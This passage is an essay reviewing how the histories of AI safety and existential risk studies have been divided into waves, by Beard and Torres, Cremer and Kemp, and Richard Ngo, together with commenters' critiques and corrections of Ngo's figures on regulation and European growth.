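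Burden et al. conclude that a "formalised academic discipline" has emerged. That seems a little generous. Many of the works they cite for the third era are blog posts and forum discussions, and one is a podcast. This fits Transformer's description of a field that grew up largely outside universities. The field is a discipline in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's looser sense, a recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study the same subject.

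### Waves of existential risk studies

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) covers existential risk studies, a wider field that includes asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Beard and Torres first set out their scheme in a 2020 report, and the 2024 version still ends in 2020. They date the field to 2002, when Bostrom published a paper that treated all existential risks as one subject, although novelists had imagined human extinction since the early nineteenth century and scientists had warned of it after the invention of nuclear weapons.

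They count three waves since then and describe each as a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their key terms, which values motivate them, how they classify risks, and what methods they use. The table compares the waves on these four criteria.

| | Transhumanist wave (from 2002) | Longtermist wave (after 2009) | Systems wave (from about 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
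| Definition of existential risk | A threat to destroy intelligent life from Earth, or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically | An event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value | No agreed definition; often "human extinction", "collapse" or "global catastrophic risk" instead |
| Values | Total utilitarianism and transhumanism | Doing the most good, including for future people | A plurality of ethical views, with more concern for people who would live through a catastrophe |
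| Classification | By outcome and by main cause | By how neglected, tractable and important a problem is | By the systems that fail, how the failure spreads, and why people don't stop it |
| Methods | Tracing causes to catastrophes; anthropic reasoning | Expected value, Bayesian probability, expert surveys, simple models | Systems theory and methods from disaster studies, ecology, law and public policy |

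Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Total utilitarians hold that an act is right if it increases the total wellbeing in the universe, so they consider a larger population of happy people better than a smaller one. Anyone who accepts both views will care about much more than survival, so Bostrom counted four kinds of existential catastrophe. In a "bang", intelligent life is wiped out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman but realise only a narrow part of what would be desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses whatever made it valuable.

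The technologies that might bring about the transhumanists' utopia, such as gene editing, nanotechnology and superintelligent machines, also seemed the most likely to prevent it. According to Beard and Torres, the transhumanists therefore needed a field that studied how to develop dangerous technologies safely. Its researchers mostly looked for the chain of events that leads from a particular cause to catastrophe, so they could break it.

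They also used anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we find ourselves at a particular place and time. In the doomsday argument, you treat yourself as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. The chance of being among them is one half if 200 billion people will ever live, and one in a thousand if 100 trillion will. Your early place in history is 500 times more probable if humanity ends relatively soon, with the smaller total, so it should make you more pessimistic than you were before. Beard and Torres report that these arguments are widely accepted within the field but that outsiders are generally sceptical.

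The longtermist wave came with effective altruism and had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Its members asked which problems were neglected, tractable and important. Many chose AI because they thought an extra researcher or dollar could do more there than on climate change or nuclear security, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a definition of existential catastrophe based on expected value, partly to cover cases such as a global dictatorship that eventually falls. While the dictatorship lasts, the future looks much worse than it did before, even if people later get lucky.

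Expected value calculations make small reductions in existential risk look enormously valuable. Bostrom considered a future with 10⁵⁴ years of life in it and supposed that this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right. Lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then save 10³² years of life on average. Bostrom's own figure, as Beard and Torres quote it, is lower, at a hundred billion times a billion lives, but either figure would outweigh anything one could do for people now alive. Critics can read the calculation as an argument against the method. Effective altruists have discussed a version of this worry called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises vast benefits in return for your obedience. It seems you should obey if the promised benefit is large enough, however improbable the promise is.

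Beard and Torres also credit effective altruists with helping to found institutions, including CSER in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018.

The systems wave began with researchers who doubted that a catastrophe would usually have one main cause. In an early example from 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh asked how much change in the Earth's systems humanity could absorb before suffering irreversible loss. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER proposed describing a catastrophe by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the failure of people or institutions to prevent it. For instance, a famine in one region threatens humanity only if something spreads it beyond that region.

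Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen distinguished a hazard from the vulnerability that makes it deadly and the exposure that connects them. If a huge volcanic eruption darkened the sky and crops failed worldwide, the eruption would be the hazard, the loss of sunlight the exposure, and the failure of agriculture the vulnerability. Separating the three reveals more ways to intervene, because people can store food even if they can't stop an eruption. It also shows how a fairly small shock could destroy a fragile society.

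Karin Kuhlemann criticized how researchers choose their subjects. She thinks they prefer "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, come from technology and fall neatly within an academic discipline. "Unsexy" risks such as soil erosion, overfishing and freshwater scarcity build up slowly and take several disciplines to understand.

In *Afterword*, Beard (2023) describes the third wave in more political terms. Its researchers study the interconnected drivers of risk as a whole rather than one risk at a time. They consider bottom-up governance, for example by communities of scientists, as well as rules from above. They are concerned with global injustice, which Beard regards as one of the causes of the present level of risk, as well as with using resources efficiently. Beard counts the chapter by Burden et al. as part of this change because it follows a shift from the abstract capabilities of AI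 towards its place in human society. This fits the chapter's passages on governance and misuse, but the research it describes at length is mostly technical.

### The techno-utopian approach and its critics

Many systems researchers also object to the values behind the earlier work, though one could prefer complex models for purely scientific reasons. Cremer and Kemp (2024) set out this objection in detail in *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021, after Beard and Torres had proposed their waves. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we may be obliged to choose whatever we expect to have the best effect on the long-run future. They present the approach as an ideal type, so a given researcher may hold only some of these views.

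Cremer and Kemp argue that these values are built into the field's basic terms. On Bostrom's original definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if a nuclear war killed everyone, or if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see the two as comparable. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They admit that a rare view can still be right, but they worry that a small group, clustered around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, may decide which risks everyone else should run.

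Cremer and Kemp also object to asking whether each hazard could kill everyone by itself. They think this favours speculative risks such as AI, for which it is easy to tell a complete story, over climate change, where extensive data limits the possible stories. They would rather ask how much an event adds to the overall likelihood of extinction. They also fear that some remedies would themselves be dangerous. Bostrom has argued that preventing catastrophe might require extreme surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. Ord's book *The Precipice* recommends research on how to build safe general AI, whereas Cremer and Kemp would have considered delaying or stopping its development.

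The last complaint fits the field less well than it did in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, which Beard and Torres count as a product of the longtermist wave, published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The complaint about definitions is harder to dismiss, though longtermists have several replies.

Ord replies by defining an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, while leaving open what that potential is. He thinks people should first reduce the risks to a very low level and only then begin a "Long Reflection" about what kind of future they want. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike, so Ord's sequence could work for those risks. It works less well when protecting one possible future means giving up another, as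 when people must decide whether to slow a technology down.

Other longtermists appeal to moral uncertainty, weighing several moral theories by how likely each is to be true instead of relying on utilitarianism alone. Cremer and Kemp point out that utilitarianism still tends to dominate the result when the future is large. For example, total utilitarianism might get a 1 percent chance of being right, and a theory that counts only the 8 billion people now alive might get the other 99 percent. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ people, which Cremer and Kemp cite as a low estimate, 1 percent of that is still 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the present population. This calculation assumes that the two theories can be compared on a single scale, which is disputed.

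Longtermists can also argue that their view doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Beard and Torres report a version in which people may value art, science or friendship instead of wellbeing, since a longer future can still hold more of what they value. They add that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction. Cremer and Kemp agree that many theories give reasons to prevent extinction but deny that many of them place most of what matters in the distant future. Their objection seems right. It weakens the claim that strong longtermism has broad moral support, but not the case for preventing extinction. It also does little to weaken MacAskill's milder longtermism, which treats the long-term future as only one key priority among others.

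The argument has extended to space colonisation, which Torres has claimed could cause suffering on an enormous scale. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković called colonisation "the only long-term option for humanity" in the title of a paper replying to Torres.

### How firm the waves are

Beard and Torres don't claim that their waves are cohesive groups or schools of thought, and they note that many researchers have moved between them without feeling any great change of mind. They also don't claim that later waves replaced earlier ones. Bostrom, for instance, is the central figure of the transhumanist wave, but they also discuss him under the systems wave for his 2019 classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities, while saying that he still thinks mainly in terms of hazards.

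The two authors also say that they belong squarely to the most recent wave, and they credit Torres with introducing one of its concepts, "agential risk", which concerns who would use a destructive technology and why. This gives them a reason to see the systems approach as a new stage rather than a minority view, though it doesn't make their history wrong. They estimate that a large portion of the field, "maybe a significant majority", were still longtermist effective altruists. If a wave is a period in which one approach dominates, the third hadn't clearly begun by 2020.

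Cremer and Kemp share many of the third wave's objections but doubt that it amounts to a paradigm. They treat the transhumanists and longtermists as a single approach and find that, although the field has grown and become more diverse, "there appears to still be no coherent alternative". The systems researchers look like a new paradigm on two of Beard and Torres's four criteria, because they have new classifications and methods. They mostly agree to disagree about values, and they have hardly begun to replace Bostrom's definition of existential risk with a widely used one of their own.

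Accounts also differ on where the border between the earlier waves falls. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* says that Bayesian reasoning became prominent with the longtermists. In the afterword, Beard lists it among the shared assumptions of the first wave. The account by Burden et al. is closer to Beard's on this point. The afterword describes the second wave as having much weaker assumptions and wanting to reach a wider audience, and doesn't mention effective altruism. Beard adds that this way of telling the history is far from universally shared.

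### Other ways of dividing the field

A chronicler who records events needs less theory. *Timeline of AI safety* has five periods, and their boundaries mostly follow who was discussing the subject, which organisations existed and who paid for them:

| Period | What characterised it |
|---|---|
| Until 1950 | Fictional warnings about robots |
| 1950–2000 | Speculation by scientists, alongside the fiction |
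| 2000–2012 | The first organisations, with close ties to transhumanism; Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn among the main funders |
| 2013–2022 | Growing mainstream attention and separation from transhumanism; Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk among the main funders |
| Late 2022 onward | ChatGPT, competition between AI companies, calls for a pause, and government involvement |

The *Timeline*'s boundary at 2000 matches that of Burden et al., and its boundary at 2013 is close to theirs, although the reasons differ. It also has a boundary at ChatGPT, which they lack. Their chapter came out in 2023, but its description of language models as generally not much help with practical tasks reflects the period just before ChatGPT. The *Timeline* agrees with Beard and Torres that AI safety moved away from transhumanism in the 2010s, but it has no equivalent of their systems wave. Its last period differs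 from earlier ones in how many people, companies and governments are involved.

All these boundaries are recent in the history of thinking about human extinction, which goes back more than two centuries. The three waves cover only the past twenty years or so. Beard mentions the work of Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, as one alternative. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* presents the recognition that humanity could destroy itself or die out as a turning point in the whole history of ideas. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* links the idea of human extinction to fossils, the discovery that people aren't so different from other animals, the spread of atheism, and faster social and technological change.

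The newest academic work focuses less on periods. *Mind the Gap!* divides AI research into safety and ethics, two traditions that exist side by side. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review the tacit assumptions behind existential AI risk and describe how the subject has entered government. They note that in October 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of AI safety, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI.

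The field's terminology has also changed. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a researcher recalls writing in 2021 that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk. More recently, someone told the researcher that they did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff". The researcher thinks the two terms might have been the other way round five years earlier. A historian who searched for either term would therefore find different people in different years. The definition of AI safety matters even more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term "Catastrophic Conception" for defining AI safety as mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Under a broader definition, a history of the field would also have to cover industrial accidents, biased algorithms and other present harms, and *Superintelligence* might not be a turning point.

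## What are Richard Ngo's three waves, and what does he say each one demanded?

Richard Ngo divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into phases to tell people how to act in the latest one. The podcast Manifold describes him as an independent AI researcher and philosopher who used to forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI at OpenAI. He gave a talk at EA Global Boston, an effective altruist conference, in 2024 and published a transcript in March 2025 as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025). He tells the two histories together because he thinks they are intertwined, at least intellectually. He called his version of the history "very stylized" and suggested that listeners take much of the talk about 80 percent as seriously as he sounded.

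Ngo says people first worked out some big ideas about the world, then built organisations to act on them, and eventually found themselves affecting national and international events. He named only the first two waves, so the last heading in this table is a description rather than his own term.

| | Orientation | Mobilisation | Influence at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates he gives | 2005–2013 | None | None |
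| Groups and events | The Future of Humanity Institute, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Giving What We Can | Open Philanthropy becomes independent; *Superintelligence* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* come out; OpenAI and a safety team at the AI company DeepMind form | FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT and goes through several crises; open letters, safety summits and government AI safety institutes follow |
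| Skills | Original thinking; willingness to drop accepted assumptions | Carrying out projects; hits-based giving | Adaptability; making sure that one's impact is positive |
| Ethical outlook | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |

Ngo calls the dates of the orientation wave a little arbitrary. The Future of Humanity Institute was founded in 2005, but he attaches no event to 2013. He doesn't say when the mobilisation wave ended. The earliest events he places after it are FTX's collapse and the release of ChatGPT, so his last wave seems to begin in November 2022, a few months before the pause letter that Ben West might have chosen. Ngo says the dates may be a bit different for causes other than AI.

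Mobilisation would then have lasted about nine years, with West's 2017 boundary in the middle. West separates waves by their causes and calls to action, which matter little to Ngo because he is asking how much the movement affected everyone else.

Some of the history fits Ngo's scheme badly. Giving What We Can was collecting pledges in 2009, which is action rather than orientation, and the Singularity Institute was already five years old when his history starts. His evidence for influence at scale is also mixed. ChatGPT came from a company he lists under mobilisation, so it could be a late result of what people did then. He also says the orientation wave's ideas have influenced prominent commentators on American politics, such as Ezra Klein and Nate Silver. This may well be true, but it would be hard to date.

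### A skill and an ethical theory for each wave

Ngo thinks people needed quite different skills to do well in each wave, and he pairs the skills with the three main families of ethical theory. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as lying, break a moral rule and are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest, kind or brave person would do.

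During orientation, people had to think about things that hardly anyone else was considering. Ngo says this takes "high-decoupling", which roughly means considering an idea apart from its associations. Someone who wondered in 2006 whether machines might wipe out humanity had to ignore how much the idea sounded like science fiction. Consequentialism suits this work because it leads people to ask what would have the biggest impact and what everyone else is missing.

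Mobilisation required people who could carry out a plan, which Ngo considers very different from sitting in an Oxford institute and thinking about the far future. It also called for hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy's term for funding many risky projects, expecting a few large successes to bring most of the benefit. Ngo thinks people needed deontology as well, because those who run a company or try to influence donors soon notice that a little lying or manipulation would help. He says some of them had it and some didn't, and he gives FTX as an extreme example of what happens without it.

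Ngo argues that people now have to give up hits-based giving and become more adaptable. A start-up founder can treat the rest of the world as fixed while building the company, but someone who wants to change the American government's approach to AI can't, because many other people will be trying to change it too. In the LessWrong discussion of the talk in March 2025, a reader called Noosphere89 replied that the world hadn't yet weighed in much on AI safety and that one could mostly treat it as fixed, though people should prepare for it to change.

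### Why scale is supposed to call for virtue

Ngo's case for virtue ethics takes up only a few minutes of the talk. It can be set out like this:

1. People who act on a very large scale can do a huge amount of harm as well as a huge amount of good.
2. Hits-based giving concentrates on the size of the successes and treats failures as cheap, so it is a bad guide when failures can be very harmful.
3. Moral rules restrain people where there are clear lines to cross, but politics has few clear lines.
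4. People who work in politics therefore have to rely on good character, which means doing the right things for the right reasons. This also makes others willing to work with them.

Hits-based giving goes wrong when a funder looks only for big successes and misses large harms. Suppose a funder gives $1 million to each of 100 projects, of which 99 achieve nothing and one does $300 million worth of good. The funder comes out $200 million ahead. If one of the 99 failures instead does $300 million worth of harm, the best project is as successful as before, but the whole portfolio has cost $100 million and achieved nothing on balance.

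Ngo contrasts founding a company with shaping AI regulation. If the company goes bust, the investors lose their money and the staff look for other jobs. A bad regulation binds people who never agreed to take the risk, including every competing company, and it stays in force until a government repeals it. There may also be no similar country without the regulation to compare against when judging the harm. So the contrast supports the idea that some failures are much worse than others.

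FTX was a company, so its collapse doesn't quite show that the bad failures happen in politics. It also misled its customers, who had not agreed to bet on its survival. Ngo's list of harms that AI safety might cause begins with speeding up AI. He told a commenter that for a long time he half-accepted that AI safety "might have messed up big-time" by leading to the founding of the companies that are building advanced AI. If it did, the mistake was made during the mobilisation wave, and the harm came from start-ups that succeeded. People needed to worry about the downside of their projects well before 2022.

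The step from rules to character is clearer in *Aligning to Virtues*, Ngo's later post on the values AI systems should have. He starts with politicians, who he says should above all have integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness, with experience in balancing them. Someone who follows a rule against lying can still mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, while someone whose character is honest will try to make sure that others have understood them correctly. This matters in politics because a lobbyist can give legislators a very misleading picture of a bill without saying anything false.

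He also argues that people agree more about virtues than about outcomes. Two voters who disagree about whether a politician has made the country better off may still agree that she keeps her word. Readers of *Aligning to Virtues* doubted how much people really agree about virtues. One asked whom a kind agent would be kind to and what a dutiful agent would be dutiful to, since people have felt bound by duty to terrible leaders. Another thought people agree on the words but disagree enormously about how to apply them. If a politician broke a promise to her party in order to vote for a safety bill, some voters would call it integrity and others disloyalty.

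Another gap in the argument is that people pass harmful regulations out of ignorance as well as bad character. An honest and conscientious legislator could ban the release of open models, which anyone can download and study, without realising how much safety researchers depend on them. Better character wouldn't have helped, unless it includes a habit of checking what a regulation would affect. Ngo has a separate remedy for ignorance, which he calls sociopolitical thinking, so he doesn't expect virtue to prevent every harmful regulation.

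Ngo doesn't want people to become more careful by feeling guilty about every mistake, pushing one another to optimise harder, and excluding anyone who might do harm. He thinks this might work in a start-up or a charity, but he doesn't want guilt-ridden people with a sense of "heroic responsibility" in charge of sensitive matters. Heroic responsibility means being responsible for making sure that a problem gets solved, not just for doing your own part.

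Noosphere89 agreed with this, except for the virtue ethics, and wanted people to treat saving the world like a job. Noosphere89 also thought Yudkowsky had been dangerously wrong to promote heroic responsibility. Chris Leong replied that treating it like a job was right for most people, but that too few took on heroic responsibility.

Ngo proposes instead that the AI safety community see itself as part of a team with the rest of humanity. He compares the community to first responders, who are important but would make a mess of things if they tried to do the whole job themselves. He had made a similar argument in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, where he wrote that people who try to control others usually provoke resistance, which makes the people seeking control more worried, so they seek more control and provoke more resistance.

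Noosphere89, a reader, rejected the idea of being on a team with everyone else. They thought survival might depend on uncooperative measures, such as restricting open models or centralising AI development, and that effective altruists should be ready to win a struggle over them. The disagreement is partly about facts. Ngo expects more people to share AI safety's concerns as AI improves, which would make it sensible to be patient and trustworthy. But if the decisive moment comes before most people are paying attention, being trustworthy could still be right but would be less useful.

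### The example of environmentalism

Ngo's main example of a movement that went wrong at scale is environmentalism. He claimed that it caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that it created the biggest obstacle to clean energy in America through a law he called the "Environmental Protection Act". He also blamed it for opposing geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), holding back new housing, and blocking golden rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He said the campaign against overpopulation had dramatically bad consequences in poorer countries. He credited the movement with directing money towards solar power.

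He then listed comparable harms he could imagine AI safety causing. Its supporters might speed up AI. They might restrict open models and so hold back interpretability research, or centralise control over AI and so make it easier for an AI system to take over. Badly designed regulation might get in the way of safety techniques that companies should use, or might leave Europe without AI start-ups. He didn't know how AI safety would affect relations between the United States and China, but thought the effect was not clearly positive. He also worried that it would make AI very annoying to use.

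Avoiding some of these dangers can make others more likely. A campaigner who worries about burdening companies with bureaucracy may help speed AI up, while one who wants to slow it down may support a regulator with too much power. It is useful to know that both mistakes are possible, but an honest and kind campaigner would still have to work out which was more likely.

Several people objected to the example. On the EA Forum, the commenter jackva, who is publicly critical of mainstream environmentalism, found Ngo's description so extreme that it was hard to take seriously. There is no Environmental Protection Act, and jackva assumed Ngo meant the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions. He added that environmentalists weren't solely responsible for the decline of nuclear power and had done a huge amount of good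 by reducing air and water pollution. But he thought Ngo was probably right that the movement had done more harm than most people realise, and that other movements should expect something similar.

Schmittendorf, another commenter, called the claim about climate change "reaching". He wrote that it would be more defensible to say early environmentalists had slowed the response to it. But he added that people had made less progress on nuclear waste at the time, and that fossil fuel companies were spreading disinformation to protect their position. Nuclear plants are expensive to build and take many years to pay for themselves, so even without protests there might have been too few to replace fossil fuels. He was also suspicious of Ngo treating opposition to geoengineering as simply a mistake, because nobody is sure how the climate would respond.

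Noosphere89 made the strongest objection to Ngo's pairing of waves and theories. This reader agreed that the restrictions on nuclear power were very foolish, but said that oil, gas and coal companies caused climate change. In the reader's view, environmentalists rejected solutions that didn't look natural, and thinking more like consequentialists would have mostly fixed the problem. A campaigner who had compared the deaths from coal smoke with the deaths from nuclear accidents might have changed sides. Ngo associates consequentialist thinking with the orientation wave, but in his main example of failure at scale, people seem to have done too little of it.

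Ngo's example could still support virtue ethics if environmentalists had lacked some virtue. Raemon, another LessWrong reader, suggested that they had, but said that this wasn't the same as being insufficiently interested in virtue ethics. Raemon's reason was that "Be virtuous" doesn't tell anyone what to do, and "It matters a lot which virtues." This seems right. Someone who spent years campaigning against a nuclear power station may have been brave, loyal, sincere and kind to her neighbours. If she lacked anything, it was probably the willingness to look for evidence that she was wrong. The virtues that Ngo later recommended for politicians don't obviously include this willingness, unless it is part of integrity.

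Ngo answered other comments on LessWrong but not Raemon's. On the EA Forum he replied to jackva at length. He admitted that his mistake about the law was embarrassing and that saying "caused" without qualification had been sloppy. But he said some of the polemic was deliberate, because he thought people already knew about most of these failures and saw each as an unfortunate accident. He believed that together they showed something was deeply wrong with the movement, and he didn't know how to get people to see this without being fairly intense. Jackva answered that he was angry about the same failures, but that such an extreme example would lose listeners over something only loosely related to the main argument. Ngo accepted that in an AI talk it had probably been "a bit of an own goal".

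In a later exchange with Ozzie Gooen, who thought the framing closely matched right-wing talking points, Ngo said that people in AI safety are good at remarking that some projects do more harm than good. They can also cite the "unilateralist's curse", which says that if many people can each take a risky step, the most optimistic person will probably take it, even if the rest think it unwise. But he thought they rarely asked what makes a movement do harm by its own standards. He expected an uncomfortable example to put most of them off, but hoped it might make a few realise how a cause that everyone around them approved of could make the world worse.

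That explains why he chose something provocative, but the example would have served him better if it had been accurate. Jackva's milder version makes the same point. A well-meaning movement that slowed the spread of nuclear power even moderately did serious harm by its own standards, whether or not it caused climate change. This supports the first premise of Ngo's argument, that large-scale action can be very harmful, but does little to support his conclusion about character.

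### Does the ethics follow from the history?

FTX appears twice in Ngo's scheme. Its deceit shows why people needed deontology during mobilisation, and its collapse is one of the events that mark the start of influence at scale. The two uses are consistent, since the company grew during the first of these periods and failed at the start of the second. But they suggest that the ethical theories and the dates are separate things that he has paired.

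Fraud and manipulation were possible throughout. A blogger in 2007 could have exaggerated an argument to frighten readers, and a charity in 2010 could have misled its donors about how many lives it was saving. A lobbyist today can lie to a legislator, which is as clearly wrong as anything a start-up might do. Each of them needed a rule against lying, and would have been a better person for not wanting to lie. Consequentialism also remained useful after 2013, because people still had to decide which projects to fund.

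The sequence is more plausible if each theory adds to the ones before it, and Ngo's wording mostly fits this. He says that people entering the mobilisation wave had to "add on" another set of skills, and that at scale deontology "just isn't enough", which doesn't mean that they no longer need it. Only hits-based giving has to be dropped. On this reading, he advises people to care about results, keep to the rules and have good motives, all of which become more necessary as the stakes rise.

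Even so, one of Ngo's own comments suggests that something was already missing in 2005. He has written that Bankman-Fried may have been extremely "value-aligned" with most of effective altruism's stated principles, but lacked the background ethics of society, which the movement mostly took for granted. If so, the early writers left out ordinary decency because they assumed their readers already had it. The omission did little damage while people were mainly writing blog posts, but a great deal once one of them was running a cryptocurrency exchange.

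Each demand Ngo describes applies to a kind of work, and all three kinds can go on at once. A philosopher advising a government in 2010 could already do harm through politics, and someone starting a small charity in 2026 can mostly treat the rest of the world as fixed. If Ngo is right about the events, more people in these communities were doing work that could affect everyone else from around 2022. More of them would then need his advice, but the reasons for following it are the same at any date.

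It is also somewhat unclear how far virtue ethics is an alternative to consequentialism here. At the end of the talk, Ngo refers to Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that the main moral theories converge from different starting points. Ngo says consequentialists who shape the world through politics have to be virtuous because nothing else leads to good consequences, which is itself a consequentialist reason for being virtuous. When a reader of *Aligning to Virtues* asked how people would choose new virtues without falling back on consequentialism, the reply was that they could use a mixture of methods, including reasoning about the consequences of different virtues. Noosphere89 could probably agree with much of this.

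Ngo later seems to want more than good character. In *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment, he claims that there is no longer any widespread definition of "alignment research" under which it is robustly good for the world. He calls for more defensible norms and for accountability mechanisms, which can restrain people whether their motives are good or bad. His worry about harm in politics now extends to the research itself. A reply, *Pragmatisation the way forward*, welcomes the diagnosis but objects that norms "will have little effect on their own" against the money and power now involved in AI. Virtues may also have little effect on their own, at least while nobody else has a reason to reward them.

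## Why does Ngo say the third wave needs sociopolitical thinking, and does his own example hold up?

Ngo wants people in the third wave to be adaptable and virtuous, but they can be both and still not know what a law will do or who will fight it. To work that out, he recommends sociopolitical thinking, which he describes as big-picture reasoning from first principles, grounded in history as far as possible. The aim is to find "deep levers", structural features of the world that will shape the coming decades but that other people haven't really noticed.

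Ngo's examples of sociopolitical thinking are Thomas Friedman on globalisation, Francis Fukuyama on the end of history and Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Ngo says Cummings thought about the social and cultural forces that shape nations while nearly everyone else was debating the economics of Brexit. Ngo allows that all three may have been wrong, but he wants more people to ask the kind of questions they asked.

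Sociopolitical thinking is quite different from the quantitative work that Ngo thinks effective altruists do well, such as estimating how many lives a charity saves per dollar. It also differs from ordinary policy work, which mostly accepts the political system as it is and tries to pass particular laws. In a 2026 comment thread, someone suggested that modelling could help convince politicians to regulate AI, for instance by barring companies from using AI less than nine months old in AI research. Ngo replied that this made sense only if a lack of good models was one of the main things holding up legislation, which he considered obviously false. He thought it more useful to ask why the AI safety community wasn't pushing for a ban on AI systems that build better AI systems. He answered that its members were too entangled with the AI companies and afraid of offending them.

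Ngo thinks effective altruists neglect such questions because they abstract away too much. They readily discuss where AI might lead in the distant future but pay much less attention to what politics will look like over the next two decades. He had been complacent too. He told a commenter that the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman did the most to start him thinking this way, and that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was the next biggest influence.

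He also wanted effective altruists to study their own past, and planned to pay perhaps $2,000 to $5,000 for good answers to questions about it. For example, he wondered how they had missed the importance of malaria vaccines when malaria had been one of their main concerns. Chris Leong suggested that people who insisted on strong evidence preferred bednets, while those willing to back something more speculative had moved on to longtermism.

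### A model with two factors

Ngo illustrated his point with a model of the world that has only two factors. He warned his audience that the model was well outside his expertise and asked them to do better.

The first factor is that technology increases the returns to talent. Ngo argues that a brilliant inventor or politician could once affect only their own country, or the places its supply chains reached, but a Google engineer can now make a change that reaches a billion people at once. He showed a chart of how long various inventions took to reach 100 million users. He recalled that the telephone took about 900 months, while ChatGPT's bar was almost too short to see. He said people at the very top gain most, and gave Musk's $200 billion fortune as an example.

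The second factor is that bureaucracy is growing. Ngo said government spending goes up as a share of the economy and never comes back down, and that the American government adds more pages of regulation each year than the year before. If the number of new pages rises steadily, the total grows with the square of time. A government that adds 10,000 pages in the first year, 20,000 in the second and so on will have 550,000 after ten years and 2.1 million after twenty. This assumes that every new page adds to the total, though some presumably amend or repeal old ones. Ngo said bureaucracies grow because they are set up to minimise the blame that falls on any one person, so nobody in them takes a stand.

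He used these factors to explain many things, including the culture wars. In his account, the left resents people who accumulate billions, and the right resents the urban elites who shape the whole country's culture. He said both sides are trying and failing to push back against the returns to talent. He blamed bureaucracy for America's lack of cheap nuclear power, since regulators require operators to keep making plants safer almost regardless of the price.

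Several of the figures behind the model have problems. Ngo marked his claim about the number of government employees as incorrect in the transcript. He had also put American government spending at roughly half of the economy, and a LessWrong reader, denkenberger, asked why another graph looked so different. Ngo answered that one graph probably included state spending and the other only federal spending, but he didn't think that explained the whole gap. Someone else had already doubted the graph, and Ngo had made a note to look into it but never did.

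Another graph suggested that an extra IQ point brings a younger cohort about twice as much income as it brought an older one. A commenter replied that the person who made the estimate had warned against projecting it into the future. The younger cohort may also have spent longer in education, which could make income rise more steeply with IQ at some ages without changing how much intelligence adds to lifetime income.

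### Did regulation make Europe fall behind?

The most damaging correction concerned Europe. Ngo showed a graph of economic growth and said that America had grown twice as fast as Europe over 20 years, basically because of regulation. Three days after Ngo published the transcript, AGB, a commenter on the EA Forum, pointed out that population growth also makes an economy grow. On Ngo's graph, the American economy grew by 55 percent from 2000 to 2022 and the European Union's by 35 percent. Over the same period, America's population grew by about 20 percent and the EU's by about 5 percent.

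To see how much this matters, divide American growth by American population growth, which gives growth per person, and then multiply by Europe's population growth:

1.55 / 1.2 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36

If the American population had grown at Europe's rate, the American economy would have grown by about 36 percent, compared with 35 percent in Europe. Population growth accounts for 19 percentage points of the actual 20-point gap. Output per person rose by about 29 percent in both places, so there is hardly any difference left for regulation to explain.

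AGB also claimed that productivity, meaning output per hour of work, had barely diverged, but this was less secure. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, cited reports that the productivity gap had widened since 1995 while the employment gap narrowed, so that the two changes cancelled out. AGB looked again and found that sources mostly agree about the present. Germans produce between 1 and 8 percent less per hour than Americans, depending on the source, and the EU as a whole produces about 18 percent less. But the sources disagree sharply about the past. One puts EU productivity in the 1990s at 74 percent of the American level, which would mean Europe has been catching up, while another puts it at 95 percent, which would mean Europe has been falling behind.

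Much later, AGB traced most of the disagreement to prices. Some series value old output at the prices of a later year, after computer chips and software had become cheap. This makes America's early lead in those goods count for less, so Europe appears to have started closer to America and then fallen further behind.

Regulation may still be harmful. It could have kept Europe poorer by the same proportion throughout, even if both economies grew equally fast per person. AGB also allowed that laws might affect growth by limiting immigration or lengthening holidays. But Ngo claimed that bureaucracy made Europe fall behind by stopping Europeans from founding companies, and his graph doesn't support that.

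### Anarchy or concentration of power

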